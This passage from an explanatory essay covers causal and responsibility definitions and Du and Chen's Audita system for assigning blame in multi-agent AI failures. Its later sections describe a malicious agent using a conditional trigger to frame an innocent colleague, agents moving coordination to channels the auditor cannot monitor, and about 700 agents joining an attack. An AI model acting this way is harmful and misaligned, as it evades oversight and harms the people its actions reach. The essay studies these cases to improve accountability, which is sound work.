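Beckers rejects the plain NESS test because it can count holding fire as a cause of death. If the first assassin doesn't shoot, his bullet doesn't hit the victim, so the second assassin's bullet does, and each of these steps meets the test. Beckers therefore counts an act as a cause only if some alternative act would not have caused the outcome along the same path or part of it. The alternative here, shooting, would have caused the death along part of the same path, so holding fire is not a cause.

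He has two objections to using the modified Halpern–Pearl definition for responsibility. In the first, A loads B's gun, B decides not to shoot, and C shoots a prisoner because B didn't. If A had not loaded the gun and B had pulled the trigger, C would have held fire and the prisoner would have lived. Loading the gun is therefore part of a cause of the death, even though nobody fired that gun. This is awkward for a program that counts parts of causes, which it must do to hold either factory responsible when both start together.

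The second objection, from Rosenberg and Glymour, concerns a gang leader who orders his followers to join him in shooting someone. They all obey, and any one of the shots would have been enough to kill the victim. If the leader had not acted, nobody would have fired, so his act passes the but-for test and is a complete cause. A follower's shot doesn't pass the test on its own, and the minimality condition stops us from adding it to the leader's act. Under the definition, therefore, only the leader caused the death.

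The 2001 version handles this case better. If the leader had done nothing and one follower had fired anyway, the death would depend on that follower's shot. Each follower therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and the leader has a degree of 1. A developer who investigates a team of AI agents needs to get this case right, because one agent often instructs the others.

### Four questions about avoidability

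Berreby and colleagues don't combine these considerations into a single score. Once their 2018 program has traced an act to an outcome, it asks four questions about what else could have happened:

| Question | Example where the answer is yes | Usual effect of a yes on responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Would it have happened anyway in this run? | Another assassin's bullet was already on its way | Lowers it |
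| Could anything else have brought it about? | Any of a man's relatives could have stopped his drug use early, as his doctor did | Lowers it |
| Was it unavoidable, whatever anyone did? | Vandals wreck a bridge an hour before a flood that would have swept it away | Lowers it |
| Did the act make it unavoidable? | A cook lights an oven and leaves, knowing that nobody else can get in to turn it off | Raises it |

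To answer the first question, the program reverses one choice and keeps everyone else's actions the same if they are still possible. For the other questions, it generates every possible combination of later choices.

The first two questions can have different answers, because an action can make a difference to an outcome without being the only way to reach it. Suppose Paul finds an injured driver, gives first aid, moves him to safety and calls for help, and the driver recovers fully. If Paul had left out only the call and done nothing in its place, the driver would have recovered only partially, so the call made a difference. But the driver could also have recovered fully without the call if Paul had helped him with muscle rehabilitation later.

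The third question is stricter than the first. If the first assassin had held fire, the second would have killed the victim, but the death was still avoidable because the second could have held fire too. The excuse "someone else would have done it" therefore doesn't show that an outcome was unavoidable. Berreby and colleagues blur this distinction when they illustrate the third question with someone who pockets money from the floor that another person would otherwise have taken. Under their definition, the loss was avoidable because the other person could have left the money there, unless the programmer treats that person's behaviour as automatic.

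Responsibility is clearest when an outcome was avoidable before the act and unavoidable afterwards. An act can also give someone a chance of avoiding an otherwise certain outcome, yet still cause it. For example, a patient will certainly die without an operation, and the operation offers a chance of survival but kills him. The operation caused his death, although it was an attempt to prevent it.

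The fourth question is useful for judging AI agents, which often work with people who can stop them. If an agent writes a command that would delete a company's records, the loss is still avoidable when a person has to approve the command, but not once the agent has run it itself and there is no other copy.

Berreby and colleagues leave preemption and overdetermination to future work. Their questions show which excuses an agent has, but a person still has to decide how much each excuse reduces the agent's responsibility.

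### Finding the AI agent at fault

When a team of AI agents fails at a task, developers often look for the one step whose correction would have prevented the failure. This is the but-for test applied to one step at a time. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, describe several such methods. One, CausalFlow, scores each step by changing it and turns the successful changes into repairs. The Who&When benchmark instead tests how well methods identify which agent made the decisive error and at which step. In the original study, the best methods, which used a language model to read the log, identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

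Finding one correctable step may be enough for a developer who wants to fix the system, but it is a poor way to divide responsibility. If two agents each made an error that was enough to ruin the task, the task would still fail if only one error were corrected. Always identifying only one agent as responsible also overlooks an agent that should have caught the error.

Du and Chen's system, Audita, is meant for accidents where companies may blame one another. Each agent signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it is acting on, and the system seals them in a record that nobody can alter unnoticed. After an accident, Audita looks for causes in two steps:

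1. *Production.* It checks whether each command had its intended effect and whether that effect contributed to the accident. It drops any command that fails, which removes preempted candidates such as Billy's throw.
2. *Dependence.* It applies the modified Halpern–Pearl definition to the remaining commands. A command's degree is 1 divided by the number of events in the complete cause plus the number of facts held fixed.

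Each agent gets the highest degree of any of its messages, so it can't change its degree by splitting one message into several. Failing to send a required message, such as an order to halt, can also be a cause. Audita then reruns the events without each supposed cause to check that the accident becomes less likely. Finally, it finds an agent culpable only if the agent was a cause of the accident and broke one of its assigned duties.

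Du and Chen tested this on teams of language models solving school maths problems, with a planner, three solvers, an agent that combined their answers and another that checked the result. They deliberately introduced faults. In 138 of 145 failures, both a solver and the agent that combined the answers were responsible. They also simulated robot accidents based on 42 public reports. The error is the total difference between the degrees a method reported and the correct ones:

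| Method | Error on maths failures | Average error on simulated accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the whole log and names a culprit | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Change one step at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |

A version of Audita that never saw the correct answers to the maths problems did slightly better, with an error of 0.159.

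These scores are less impressive than they look, because Du and Chen derived the correct answers from the same combination of duties and Chockler–Halpern degrees that Audita uses. Much of the improvement also comes from the duties. Without them, Audita did no better than changing one step at a time on the maths failures, and did worse than the language model on the simulated accidents. Several of the simpler methods also made almost no errors on ordinary preemption.

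The most useful result comes from 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault. Audita blamed no one, while the language model, Qwen2.5-72B, blamed someone every time, even though the prompt allowed it to answer "none". Qwen2.5-72B is old by late 2026, so newer models may make this mistake less often.

Audita also must be able to rerun events. On the 184 logs in Who&When, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for language models given the same logs.

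Another of Du and Chen's experiments shows why it is unsafe to base blame on causation alone. A malicious agent can adopt the rule "if my colleague sends a message, issue the harmful command, and otherwise behave". The colleague's innocent message then counts as a cause of the harm under the but-for test. In 600 simulated attacks like this, the innocent agent always had a degree of responsibility of 1, but Audita never classified it as culpable, because it had broken no duty. This protection depends on the list of duties. When Du and Chen changed the standard but kept the causal facts the same, the verdict on culpability changed in 69.8% of cases.

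The record must also be complete. When 31% of the agents' coordination was moved to channels that Audita could not monitor, it missed some of the responsibility but did not assign blame wrongly.

### When hundreds of agents take part

In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 AI agents had joined one attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Perhaps no single agent was necessary for the attack.

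In one imaginary case, 700 agents carry out an attack that would have succeeded with any 100 of them. One agent's participation is decisive only if exactly 99 others take part, which would require removing 600 of the other 699, so each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/601. If each was certain that the others would go ahead, each has a blameworthiness of zero. Under Beckers's definition, however, all 700 are responsible, because each could have avoided being a cause without making the attack any more likely to succeed.

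Under Audita's rule, every agent that broke a duty by joining would be culpable, however small its degree of responsibility. The rule is hard to apply because each additional candidate doubles the search time. Du and Chen put the limit at about eight candidates for an answer within a second.

A more practical first step is to treat the agents as a group, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do with the fishermen. The group could have refrained, so its blameworthiness is close to 1. Somebody still has to persuade each fisherman to catch less. If the 700 agents are copies of one model, stopping any one of them would not have prevented the attack, but the model's developer can change how all of them behave by retraining it.
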